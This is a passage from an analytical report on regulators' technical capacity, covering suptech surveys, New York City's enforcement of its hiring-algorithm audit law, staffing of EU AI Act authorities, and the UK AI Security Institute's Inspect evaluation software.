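Gambacorta and colleagues read the last row as the effect of having all three strategies. But in an ordinary model with interaction terms, the total effect for an authority with all three depends on all seven estimates. Adding them gives about 47, more tools than any authority in the sample had. This sum is only a rough check because the model is not linear, and the rows may instead stand for separate groups of authorities. Still, it is hard to have much confidence in either 20 or 24.

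The sample is also small for such a complicated question. Only 26% of the authorities had a suptech strategy, so at most 29 of the 112 could have had all three. The second equation has 27 explanatory variables in this version and uses only the authorities with at least one tool. The 95% confidence interval for the last row is about 8 to 40.

The negative numbers are the best reason not to treat any of these estimates as effects. Having only a data governance strategy was associated with eight fewer tools, more plausibly because some authorities write a strategy when they have few tools and want more than because writing one makes them lose tools. Having only a suptech strategy was associated with seven more proofs of concept, as one would expect from an authority that had just begun. The paper's explanation, which could also be true, is that a single strategy is not enough and that suptech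 strategies tend to favour experiments over implementation.

In the early results of the 2024 survey, 14% of authorities with a formal suptech strategy had more than five tools in operation, compared with 3% of those without one. But authorities with one strategy probably often have others too, so this simple comparison doesn't separate the effect of the suptech strategy from the effects of whatever usually accompanies it.

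### Does a dedicated unit cause more use?

The estimate for dedicated units is more believable than the one for strategies, but it has similar problems. An authority with fifteen tools may create a unit to look after them, or a governor who cares about technology might both set up a unit and pay for the tools. Nobody assigned units at random, and a single survey can't show whether the unit or the tools came first.

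A unit could also make an authority's tools easier to count. Senior officials fill in the survey, and those in a large authority may not know about every system its departments have built. If there is a unit, someone probably has a list. The authority would then report more tools than a similar one without a unit, even if both had the same number. The surveys rely entirely on self-reports, and one of the paper's four authors is affiliated with the Lab that collected the data.

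The hospital studies of trained technicians strengthen the case for a unit because they relied on counts of broken machines rather than managers' answers. A much better test would track authorities before and after they created a unit and compare them with authorities that had not yet created one.

Even if the effect on deployment is real, it does not show how much anyone uses the tools, because "deployed" in the survey means only that a tool is fully operational. Gambacorta and colleagues cite earlier research in which only a few authorities said that suptech had become integral to their supervision. The survey gives some information on whether tools are installed, but little on whether they inform decisions or are maintained.

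Many authorities seem poorly placed to maintain their tools. In the 2024 survey, 32% had no dedicated budget for suptech. Lack of data analysis skills was a barrier for 63%, lack of technical IT skills for 60%, and lack of money for 51%.

### AI tools in emerging economies

AI suptech is at an earlier stage. Of the 76 authorities that answered Gambacorta and colleagues' questions on AI, 41% had at least begun to explore it, but only 7%, or five authorities, had fully deployed an AI tool. Those that relied entirely on outside suppliers were 62 percentage points less likely to have any AI project than those that built their tools in-house. This would be worrying for anyone who gives AI tools to regulators, but the estimate comes from only 36 authorities, very few of which can have relied on suppliers alone.

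CGAP reports that the share of authorities in emerging economies that were piloting AI tools or using them on a limited basis rose from 17% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. It also cites a World Bank survey of 27 authorities, 17 of them in Africa. AI was a board-level priority for most of the 27, but none of the African authorities had yet used it for a core supervisory task.

Most emerging-economy authorities with suptech say it helps. In the 2025 survey, 71% said it had automated or streamlined their work, and 62% said it had improved their ability to detect and reduce risks. In 2024, the figure for detecting and reducing risks was 82% across all authorities, and those in emerging economies were more positive than the rest. The software is unlikely to have become so much worse in a year, so these percentages, like the ones for adoption, probably depend a good deal on who answers.

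CGAP gives a few examples of an AI tool leading to action. In India, a pilot project by CGAP and the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub used language software to find harmful, unregulated lending apps, which then went on a watch list. Australia's securities regulator uses AI to find illegal or misleading investment promotions online and has them taken down. In both cases, an official can check the tool's output in a few minutes, and the next step is obvious. This may be why these tools got further than more ambitious projects, although two examples aren't enough to establish that.

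Many of the obstacles in the brief also arise in other kinds of transfer. Old IT systems do not work well with AI, and authorities often lack the computing power to run it. In the World Bank survey, 35% of authorities face legal barriers to using cloud services instead. Good training data are scarce, as Sinitic found in Manila.

According to CGAP, most emerging-economy authorities have officially adopted risk-based supervision, which means giving more attention to the firms most likely to cause harm, but only a few have fully changed how they work. This obstacle to using new tools gets less attention than others. If an authority still inspected every bank on a fixed two-year cycle, its inspectors would visit the same banks in the same order even if they had a model that ranked banks by risk and was accurate, up to date and easy to run. Training them to use the model would not help until the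 authority let them change the schedule based on the ranking.

Financial firms are adopting AI faster than their supervisors are. According to National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds*, 40% of 130 regulators in another Cambridge survey were still exploring AI and 2% were at the most advanced stage, while 40% of financial firms were in one of the two most advanced stages. CGAP cites a finding that 59% of financial authorities do not monitor AI for discrimination, exclusion or systematic bias.

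Hiring is unlikely to close this gap soon. In a survey cited by CGAP, nearly 90% of central banks said recruitment had become harder over five years, especially in IT, data science and AI. Some authorities instead borrow private-sector experts through short remote secondments, like those Wellington and Resch describe.

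## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the city's law on hiring algorithms and has acknowledged that its technical skill is limited. It had an alternative to hiring technical staff, which many financial supervisors find difficult, because the city's Office of Technology and Innovation had agreed to help. Both agencies are part of the city government, so the help didn't depend on a donor or require a purchase. But when the New York State Comptroller's office audited the first two years of enforcement, it found that the department had made little use of the help.

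The city passed the law, Local Law 144, in 2021, and the department began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance*, an academic study, calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen job applicants or employees being considered for promotion must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The department can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day.

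The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways to meet that test: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. The law would not apply to an employer that gives an algorithm's score a weight of 40% and an interview 60%, and never lets the score overrule the interview, even though the score could decide many close cases. Employers have what *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them.

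### What a bias audit contains

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. According to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*, the department neither approves auditors nor keeps a list of them.

The main calculation is the *impact ratio*, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

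$$\text{impact ratio of a group} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

If the tool selects 20 of 40 male applicants and 9 of 30 female applicants, the selection rates are 50% for men and 30% for women. The impact ratio is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6, for women and 1 for men.

Auditors have to calculate the ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal differences that the separate figures hide, as in this invented example:

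| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 20 | 12 | 60% | 1.00 |
| White men | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.67 |
| Black women | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.67 |
| White women | 20 | 12 | 60% | 1.00 |

Here the tool selects half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants, so an audit that calculated results for sex and race separately would give each group a ratio of 1.

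Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio that a hiring tool must meet. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal discrimination law, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But an employer whose audit shows 0.6 can publish that number and keep using the tool without violating the city's law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting or rejecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how far above or below the median people score. Suppose four men score 90, 90, 40 and 40, and four women score 60, 60, 40 and 40. The median is 50, half of each group scores above it, and the impact ratio is 1. If the employer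 interviews only people who score above 80, it will interview two men and no women.

One decision can greatly change a small group's ratio. If a group has four applicants, selecting one instead of two halves its ratio. JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules* notes that even the example tables in the city's rules include groups this small. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the sample, but must justify this and still report the group's numbers. The published summary must also give the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. If 700 of 1,000 applicants did not state their race, the ratios by race describe only the other 300.

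The rules leave auditors considerable discretion. Audits normally use historical hiring data, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that employers may not have collected applicants' demographics, in which case auditors may need synthetic data to get statistically significant results. The rules also do not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process. An official can easily check the arithmetic in a posted audit, but needs more expertise to judge whether the auditor used suitable data.

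### How many employers posted audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators examined 391 employers and recorded what an ordinary job applicant could find. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives smaller numbers for the same research, 14 audits and 12 notices from 267 employers, perhaps because it describes an earlier stage or a subset. In both counts, investigators found audits from about 5% of employers.

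The researchers warn against concluding that the 95% of employers with no posted audit were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use an automated tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". If only 18 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, all of them could have complied, but if 180 did, only one in ten had posted an audit.

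The published audits may also overstate how fair the tools are. Most showed ratios that met the federal rule of thumb, while other research cited in the study suggests that many hiring tools do not. The researchers therefore suspect that employers post good results and withhold bad ones. A bad audit could be evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, so a lawyer might reasonably advise that publishing nothing is less risky. The maximum fine for one violation is about $550,000 over a full year, but the department can impose it only if it notices the violation.

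Other counts of audits are also low. Researchers found only 19 audits linked to the law in its first six months. A later search for every public audit had found 116 by early November 2024, with considerable difficulty.

### Where the complaints went

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. The Comptroller's auditors examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and found that it had received hardly any. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes the number only as "very few". RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a less reliable source, reports two complaints in two years.

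The auditors made test calls to 311, the city's general phone line, to see what happened to complaints. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department, and RiskTemplate reports that 3 of 12 were routed correctly. With so few calls, the true rate of misrouting could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to send the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Staff did not log most of the test calls as complaints about hiring algorithms, and the department's website did not explain how to file one.

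The low number of complaints probably has less to do with misrouted calls than with applicants seldom knowing that an algorithm rejected them, especially if the employer never gave the required notice. If the department received two complaints, both by phone, and only a quarter of callers got through, about eight people tried to complain in two years, which is still very few for a city the size of New York. Routing every call correctly would therefore probably help only a little.

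### The review of 32 companies

The department also reviewed 32 companies that had posted bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting.

The 17 are potential violations, and several could involve the same company, so they don't show that more than half of the companies broke the law. Nobody has established how many a full investigation would confirm. Still, differences of judgement in a few borderline cases are not enough to explain a gap of 17 to 1.

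The result is more worrying because of how the department chose the 32 companies. It took them from lists published by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all of them had posted audits, so the sample excluded employers that ignored the law completely. These were probably some of the more careful employers, and their documents were already public, so reviewing them should have been the easiest part of the department's job.

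### The technology office's unused help

To help with such reviews, the department had an arrangement with the Office of Technology and Innovation, which was available to assess whether the law covered a tool and whether an employer had complied. The department also had a formal set of procedures called the Enforcement Workbook.

Accounts of the Comptroller's findings differ slightly on how little the department used the workbook and the technology office. DLA Piper reports that the department neither followed the workbook nor consulted the office when deciding whether companies might have broken the law. Timko and Schmidt describe the procedures and the office's resources as "largely unused", and National Law Review says the department did not consistently draw on the office when deciding which tools the law covered. These accounts are compatible if staff asked for help occasionally but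 not for the 32 reviews. The department may therefore have made some use of this support, but it clearly did not make it part of its routine work.

Most of the obstacles in the earlier cases were absent in New York. The workbook needed no spare parts, computing or data connection, and the experts worked for the same city. But staff often did not ask the experts for help, whereas staff in the Nepalese hospitals asked for a technician and waited months.

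The reasons staff did not ask for help are partly guesswork. The department blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints, and consulting another office also takes time. It received almost no complaints, so staff had few occasions to get into the habit of asking. Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity suggests that officials may also need some technical knowledge to notice that an audit raises a technical question. A page of impact ratios with an auditor's name on it can look complete to someone who does not know what is missing. If so, the officials who most need help will be the least likely to request it.

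Some problems did not require expert advice. Checking whether an audit is on a company's website, or whether the auditor has ties to the vendor, takes more patience than statistical skill, and a good checklist might have been enough. The technology office could have helped most with questions about data and methods, but nobody has tested how many of the 17 potential violations its staff would have found.

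### The department's reply and changes in 2026

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance because the department received almost no complaints and reviewed only companies that had posted audits.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection nonetheless accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it promised to consult the technology office, review bias audits more thoroughly and monitor whether employers renew them each year. It also promised clearer instructions for complaints, better complaint tracking and training for staff in different divisions. Investigators would use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools as well as documents.

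The steps the department declined to take may matter more, because better complaint handling will have little effect if few people know they have something to complain about. The department would not study why complaints were so rare or set up a process to look for violations that no one had reported. The Comptroller's auditors had shown one way to do this by searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that might be using hiring algorithms. The department also declined to fully investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found, though it said it might look at some.

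The department has since gained more resources under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, an increase of about 16%. In September 2026 Levine announced a Research and Analytics Division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, who will help build cases. The division's initial budget is $4 million, or about $111,000 per person.

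A division like this could fix the weakness the Comptroller found, because its experts would work beside the investigators and could spot problems without waiting for a call. It is unclear whether the division will spend much time on hiring algorithms. The department's early priorities under Levine include algorithmic decisions, but also pricing, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay.

The technology office has also begun sending people to work with other agencies. The NYC Mayor's Office announced in July, in *Mayor Mamdani Launches Public Interest Technology (PIT) Crew* (2026), that the first team would help the department build an online complaint portal. The portal is for people who have trouble cancelling subscriptions, so it won't help job applicants unless the city extends it.

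The department and two other city agencies also issued a joint policy statement on enforcement and AI, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including those used in hiring, affect employees. Neither the statement nor the law changes what a bias audit must contain or who has to publish one.

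The department's September 2026 settlement with the delivery company DoorDash gives it another way to find violations. WilmerHale reports that DoorDash must set up a system for workers to send information about their trips directly to the department, where the new division will check it for violations. Delivery workers know which trips they made and what they earned, but a rejected job applicant usually has no comparable record of what an algorithm did.

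## National authorities under the EU AI Act

While New York's law covers one use of algorithms in one city, the European Union's AI Act covers AI in hiring, lending, policing, medical devices, lifts and much else across 27 countries. National agencies have to enforce most of it, and few of them are likely to have much experience of testing AI. But the Act requires their governments to fund them properly and gives them access to outside experts, support that recipients of free tools usually lack.

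### Who enforces what

A *market surveillance authority* is a national body that checks products already on the market and, under the AI Act, AI systems too. These authorities can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. They can also see a provider's data sets and source code, and anyone may complain to them, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Each country also needs a notifying authority, which approves the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. A country with several market surveillance authorities must choose one as its single point of contact.

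*General-purpose models*, such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3, can do many different tasks. Only the AI Office, part of the European Commission in Brussels, enforces the rules for them. Since July 2026 the Office has also had sole charge of some AI systems, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for critical infrastructure and certain other uses, and AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. In practice the work divides roughly like this:

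| AI system | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that made the underlying model | AI Office |
| The system that recommends posts on a very large social network | AI Office |
| A CV-screening tool that a start-up built on another company's model | National market surveillance authority |
| A bank's own credit-scoring system | National financial supervisor |
| A safety component in a lift | National authority that already checks lifts |

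A national authority that suspects a violation by a system in the first two rows can ask the AI Office to act. The Office should reply within four months, either announcing that it will use its powers or explaining why not.

### The duty to provide staff and money

Article 70 of the Act requires governments to give their authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. Each authority must have enough staff "permanently available" who have an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. Governments must review these needs every year. They also had to report to the Commission on their authorities' staff and funding by August 2025, and must do so every two years after that.

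On paper, Article 70 solves the staffing and funding problems seen in the earlier cases. Nepal's small hospitals had no approved posts for technicians, and almost a third of the financial authorities in one survey had no budget for suptech. A government that followed Article 70 would create permanent posts and pay for them, which is most of what an authority needs to use and maintain its tools.

Article 70 does not define "adequate" resources or set a minimum number of staff. Each government assesses its own authorities and reports to the Commission, which passes the reports to the European AI Board. The Board has one representative from each member state, so governments that underfund their authorities help decide whether it recommends any change. Article 70 does not require anyone to publish the reports.

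Funding was a concern before the first deadline. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who helped draft parts of the Act, told a conference in May 2025 that "most member states are almost broke." *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* (Riley, 2025) reports that Zenner said countries already struggled to fund their data protection agencies, which were also losing technical staff to companies that paid far more. He expected authorities to need at least two to three years to build capacity, and he doubted that governments would want to enforce the rules against AI companies in which they were investing heavily. If he is right about that, some governments could choose not to have competent authorities even if they could afford them.

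### How many authorities exist

Governments had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study published later that year, reports that most were behind schedule one week before the deadline. Marcelin counted the contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, made its own count in June. The most recent figures come from the Greek newspaper article *Ευρώπη: Αδυναμία συνεννόησης για την ΑΙ* (Oikonomikos Tachydromos, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico.

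| Count | Finished | Partly done or provisional | Nothing yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcelin, March 2026 | 8 contact points listed | Not counted separately | 19 not listed |
| Future of Life Institute, June 2026 | 9 countries | 12 | 6 |
| Oikonomikos Tachydromos, November 2026 | 11 countries | 10 | 6 |

More than a year after the deadline, then, 16 of 27 governments had still not finished the first step.

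The March figure of eight is not fully reliable. In an April copy of the Commission's list, three of the eight entries (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) were marked to show that the national decision was not final. The list also had blanks for Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which had already named their authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute. Denmark's law had been in force since August 2025. The list therefore included some countries too early and others too late, and its total was close to correct partly by chance.

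The June and November counts each include six countries with no authority. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria and Croatia are in both, but Slovakia and Hungary replaced Estonia and Greece in the November count. Hungary's inclusion is the most surprising, because the Future of Life Institute cites a 2025 government decree that appointed a minister as the market surveillance authority. Perhaps the Commission does not regard that decree as a complete designation.

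Estonia may also have made only modest progress. The Commission criticised the country's delay after the August 2026 enforcement date, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. The responsible minister, Liisa Pakosta, replied that the necessary decisions could come at the start of the next parliament. She partly blamed the EU, which had been rewriting its own rules.

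Estimates differ by a factor of almost fifty on how many authorities there will be once every country has finished. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, found 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 countries, while the law firm CMS, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, estimates about 2,000 in the EU alone.

The smaller number is almost certainly too low, because Ireland alone has designated 15 authorities and a draft Dutch law proposes ten more. The larger one seems to come mainly from lists of agencies that already check toys, lifts, fertilisers and other products, any of which may contain AI. CMS's examples include Greece's recycling agency and the regional inspectorate for economic activities in Madeira. Most of these agencies may rarely see an AI case. But if Article 70 applies to all of them and each needs just two AI specialists,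 the EU would need 4,000 specialists. CMS doubts that most of the authorities could interpret the source code that the Act allows them to demand.

These counts also do not show whether an authority has the staff to do its work, just as counts of installed radiation detectors do not show whether the detectors are used. An authority can exist in law while the person responsible for AI has several other jobs.

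### Hiring at the AI Office

The AI Office has struggled to find staff even though it has more money and prestige than most national authorities. In autumn 2025 it had just over 125 employees and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In August 2026, Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* put the total at about 145, citing a Commission official. That is a net gain of about 20 people in most of a year.

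Transformer describes several causes:

- Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions.
- Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.
- Staff must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance nationalities.
- Many European AI experts have moved to the United States or prefer cities other than Brussels.

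A public body can be given more freedom over pay and the nationality of its staff. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, can pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality. In August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. At least two people had left the AI Office to join it that year.

The unit that supervises the most powerful models has 36 people according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and 37 according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. It had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. His staff can demand access to models from companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and the Commission can impose fines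 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover on companies that refuse. Dagens PS suggests the job will probably take more than 150 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had earlier asked for at least 200 across the safety and compliance units.

AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people. This figure probably refers to additional posts for new supervisory tasks, not to the size of the existing safety unit. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which proposed giving the Office more systems to supervise, estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time posts, of which 15 could be filled by moving existing staff, leaving 38.

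The Omnibus also promised the AI Office adequate resources, but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money still depends on the yearly budget. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting criticism that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and spending too little on enforcement.

National authorities need many of the same specialists. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that the Office's salaries would be good in any EU country and in almost any other sector. A national regulator that pays ordinary civil service rates presumably offers less.

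### Later dates for high-risk systems

The Act's most demanding rules apply to *high-risk* systems. These include AI for uses listed in an annex, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI used as a safety component in products that already need independent checks. Providers must manage the risks, use suitable data, document their work and make human oversight possible. An authority will often need technical staff to judge whether they have done so.

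The Omnibus postponed these rules:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The official reasons for the delay include the late arrival of technical standards and the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities". Governments that missed their own deadline therefore contributed to a delay that gives companies more time. The Commission had wanted the rules to start when standards and other support were available, but the final law sets fixed dates. The rules will therefore apply in December 2027 even in a country whose authority is not ready.

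Zenner estimated that authorities would need two to three years to get ready. If governments started hiring when he spoke, their authorities would be ready between May 2027 and May 2028 at the earliest, so the new dates are about right. But many governments had not even chosen an authority by then. Postponement also removes a reason to hire, because a finance ministry can reasonably question the need for new inspectors before the postponed rules apply.

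National authorities already have some work. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are machines, and deepfakes have needed labels. A ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent follows on 2 December 2026, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. An official can check whether a chatbot identifies itself without a test harness. An authority that starts with such cases could develop procedures and get used to handling complaints before the harder technical work begins.

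### Help on request

Article 84 of the Act requires the Commission to designate at least one *Union AI testing support structure*, in effect a shared laboratory, so that authorities do not have to do all their testing alone. Under the EU's general law on product checks, such facilities test products at the request of authorities and develop new methods of analysis. For AI, they must also give independent technical or scientific advice to the Commission, the Board and market surveillance authorities. Their purpose, according to Recital 152, is to strengthen the capacities of member states. Article 84 itself sets no deadline for designating one.

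Under Articles 68 and 69, the Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts to support the AI Office and national authorities that ask for help. Verdict reports that the Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser, and that the panel has 60 members. Even if the AI Office needed none of their time, there would be only about two experts for each member state.

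Countries may have to pay fees for this expert help, and the Omnibus set those fees at the rate the Commission pays. The change is probably fair, but a small regulator without a consultancy budget would need approval for the expense and might go without the help.

New York's investigators hardly used the expert help available to them, perhaps because knowing when to ask takes some technical knowledge. The Act's shared support may likewise be most useful to authorities that have already hired a few of the staff Article 70 requires.

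### Tools from data protection authorities and UNESCO

Authorities can also use tools and training from other public bodies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, offers a free program for auditing websites and a checklist for auditing AI. It commissioned both through its Support Pool of Experts, a scheme for hiring outside specialists. The program records what a website does during a visit, such as which cookies it sets. It does not test AI models, but it is a useful comparison because its purpose is so specific. Most data protection authorities already investigate websites, so the program speeds up work they would do anyway, as the IAEA's licensing software does for radiation regulators.

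CNIL, the French data protection authority, is helping to build software that tests whether someone could extract personal data from a trained AI model, and it plans to use the software itself. Its partners in the project, called PANAME, include France's cybersecurity agency and researchers from Inria, the national computing institute. Because CNIL is helping to build the tests, its staff should understand how they work, an advantage that an authority downloading the finished software would not have.

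With support from the European Commission, UNESCO has worked with the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure on how to supervise AI. The project mainly produces case studies and trains officials, so it has no software to maintain, but it does have to keep up with staff turnover and changes in the law. The authority looks like a sensible partner, since the draft Dutch law of April 2026 would make it the country's single point of contact and put it and the data protection authority jointly in charge of coordination.

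In some countries, data protection tools may not reach the office that leads AI supervision. Cullen International, a research company, surveyed 19 countries in April 2026 and found that nine had given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators, or planned to. A telecoms regulator could also download the Board's checklist, but it would lack the colleagues, past cases and training that help a data protection authority use the checklist. Luxembourg plans to put its data protection authority in charge, while in Denmark and Malta the data protection authority is one of several market surveillance authorities.

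It is also less clear who is responsible for maintaining the website program than it would be for a machine with a service contract. The program's code is public, so any authority can fix it, but nobody is obliged to. The Board does have a continuing reason to keep it working, because its own members use it, whereas most donors of hospital equipment had no such reason once they had left.

Published cases are a poor guide to how often authorities use these tools. If a scan reveals that a website sets advertising cookies without consent, the decision will describe the violation but may not name the program. If the scan finds nothing wrong, there will probably be no decision. So a lack of published cases would not be evidence that the tools go unused. We would learn much more by asking authorities how many of their investigations in the past year included a scan.

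### One laboratory or 27

Governments could rely mainly on a central laboratory, or they could give every authority its own tools. The case for a central laboratory rests on cost and scarce staff. Suppose it costs an amount $F$ per year to keep a set of AI tests up to date. If $n$ authorities each maintain their own set, they spend $nF$ in total. If one laboratory maintains the tests for everyone, the total is $F + nc$, where $c$ is what each authority spends per year on working with the laboratory. The cost of running an individual test is about the same either way, so it drops out. The laboratory is cheaper whenever

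$$c < \frac{n-1}{n}F$$

With 27 authorities and an invented upkeep cost of €500,000, the laboratory is cheaper if $c$, the cost to each authority of working with it, is below about €481,000, which is nearly the cost of doing everything alone. The laboratory might also need only one team of specialists instead of 27, and every country would get an updated test at the same time.

The calculation assumes that one set of tests suits everyone. That is plausible for a lift component, because the same EU law applies in Greece and Finland, but less so for a system that sorts benefit claims written in Estonian under Estonian welfare rules. A laboratory can also develop a queue, and if large countries send most of the requests, a small one may wait as long as the Nepalese hospitals did. A dangerous system could stay on the market in the meantime. Any mistake the laboratory makes would also affect all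 27 countries.

Supporters of local tools can also argue that AI is hard to separate from the products and services that contain it. CMS argues that nobody can now regulate banks without regulating how they use AI, so the banking supervisor has to be involved. The supervisor's officials know what a normal loan decision looks like, which a general AI laboratory may not. They would also learn from running the tests themselves. Cohen and Levinthal's research on absorptive capacity implies that an authority that only receives finished reports will gradually lose the ability to question them.

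The strongest objection to giving 2,000 agencies a test harness is that most do not have the staff to run it, so far more would receive it than use it. The few that did run it might use different versions, get different scores for the same system and reach contradictory decisions. The Act has a procedure for such conflicts, in which the Commission decides whether a disputed national measure is justified, but this takes time. Pakosta wants a central EU authority to supervise AI, which goes further than sharing a laboratory. That would avoid the contradictions, but it would also weaken the link with officials who know the sector.

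Keeping tests up to date looks like the task most worth centralising, as regulators in some other fields have found with their own shared work. Deciding what to test and how to respond to the results is harder to move to Brussels. If test maintenance were centralised, each authority would still need a few people who can write a good request and challenge a bad report. That is much less than Article 70 requires, but still more than some countries are likely to have.

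A laboratory under the Commission's pay and nationality rules would probably have the same hiring problems as the AI Office. But the Commission only has to designate a testing structure under Article 84, so it may be able to choose an institute that already has the staff.

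## Inspect and the government AI institutes

The UK's well-staffed AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has given away its testing software, Inspect, since May 2024. The UK government's launch announcement, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), lists "international governments" among the intended users. The institute wrote Inspect for its own evaluations and still uses it. That makes Inspect a more promising gift than equipment bought specially for someone else, but it also means that the software suits an organisation with dozens of engineers.

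### How Inspect works

An evaluator can write a test once in Inspect and run it on models from more than 20 providers. The documentation, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, uses a "capture the flag" task as an example. The model has to explore a small computer system and find a hidden string of text, the flag. A run works like this:

1. The *dataset* supplies the tasks. Each has an input, such as the instructions for the challenge, and a target, in this case the flag.
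2. The *solver* produces an answer. For a simple question, it just sends the text to the model. For the flag task it is an *agent*, a loop in which the model plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and repeats.
3. *Tools* let the agent act. Here it can run system commands and Python code.
4. A *sandbox*, or isolated environment, keeps the model's code away from the tester's own files and network.
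5. The *scorer* compares the answer with the target. It can look for the flag automatically, but free-form answers often need a second model as a judge.
6. The *log* records what the model did at each step, so a person can see why it failed.

Inspect installs with one command. Most of the ready-made tests are in a companion library, Inspect Evals, which has more than 200. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) recommends 100 GB of free disk space and says most tests need only 0.5 GB of memory, though a few need 32 GB. An ordinary office computer can therefore run most of them if the model runs on another machine.

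### Who uses it

More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. An old snapshot in ecosyste.ms' *Inspect* shows 1,281 stars (bookmarks) and 286 copies of the code on GitHub. These figures measure interest among programmers and don't distinguish a student who bookmarks the code once from a government that runs it every week.

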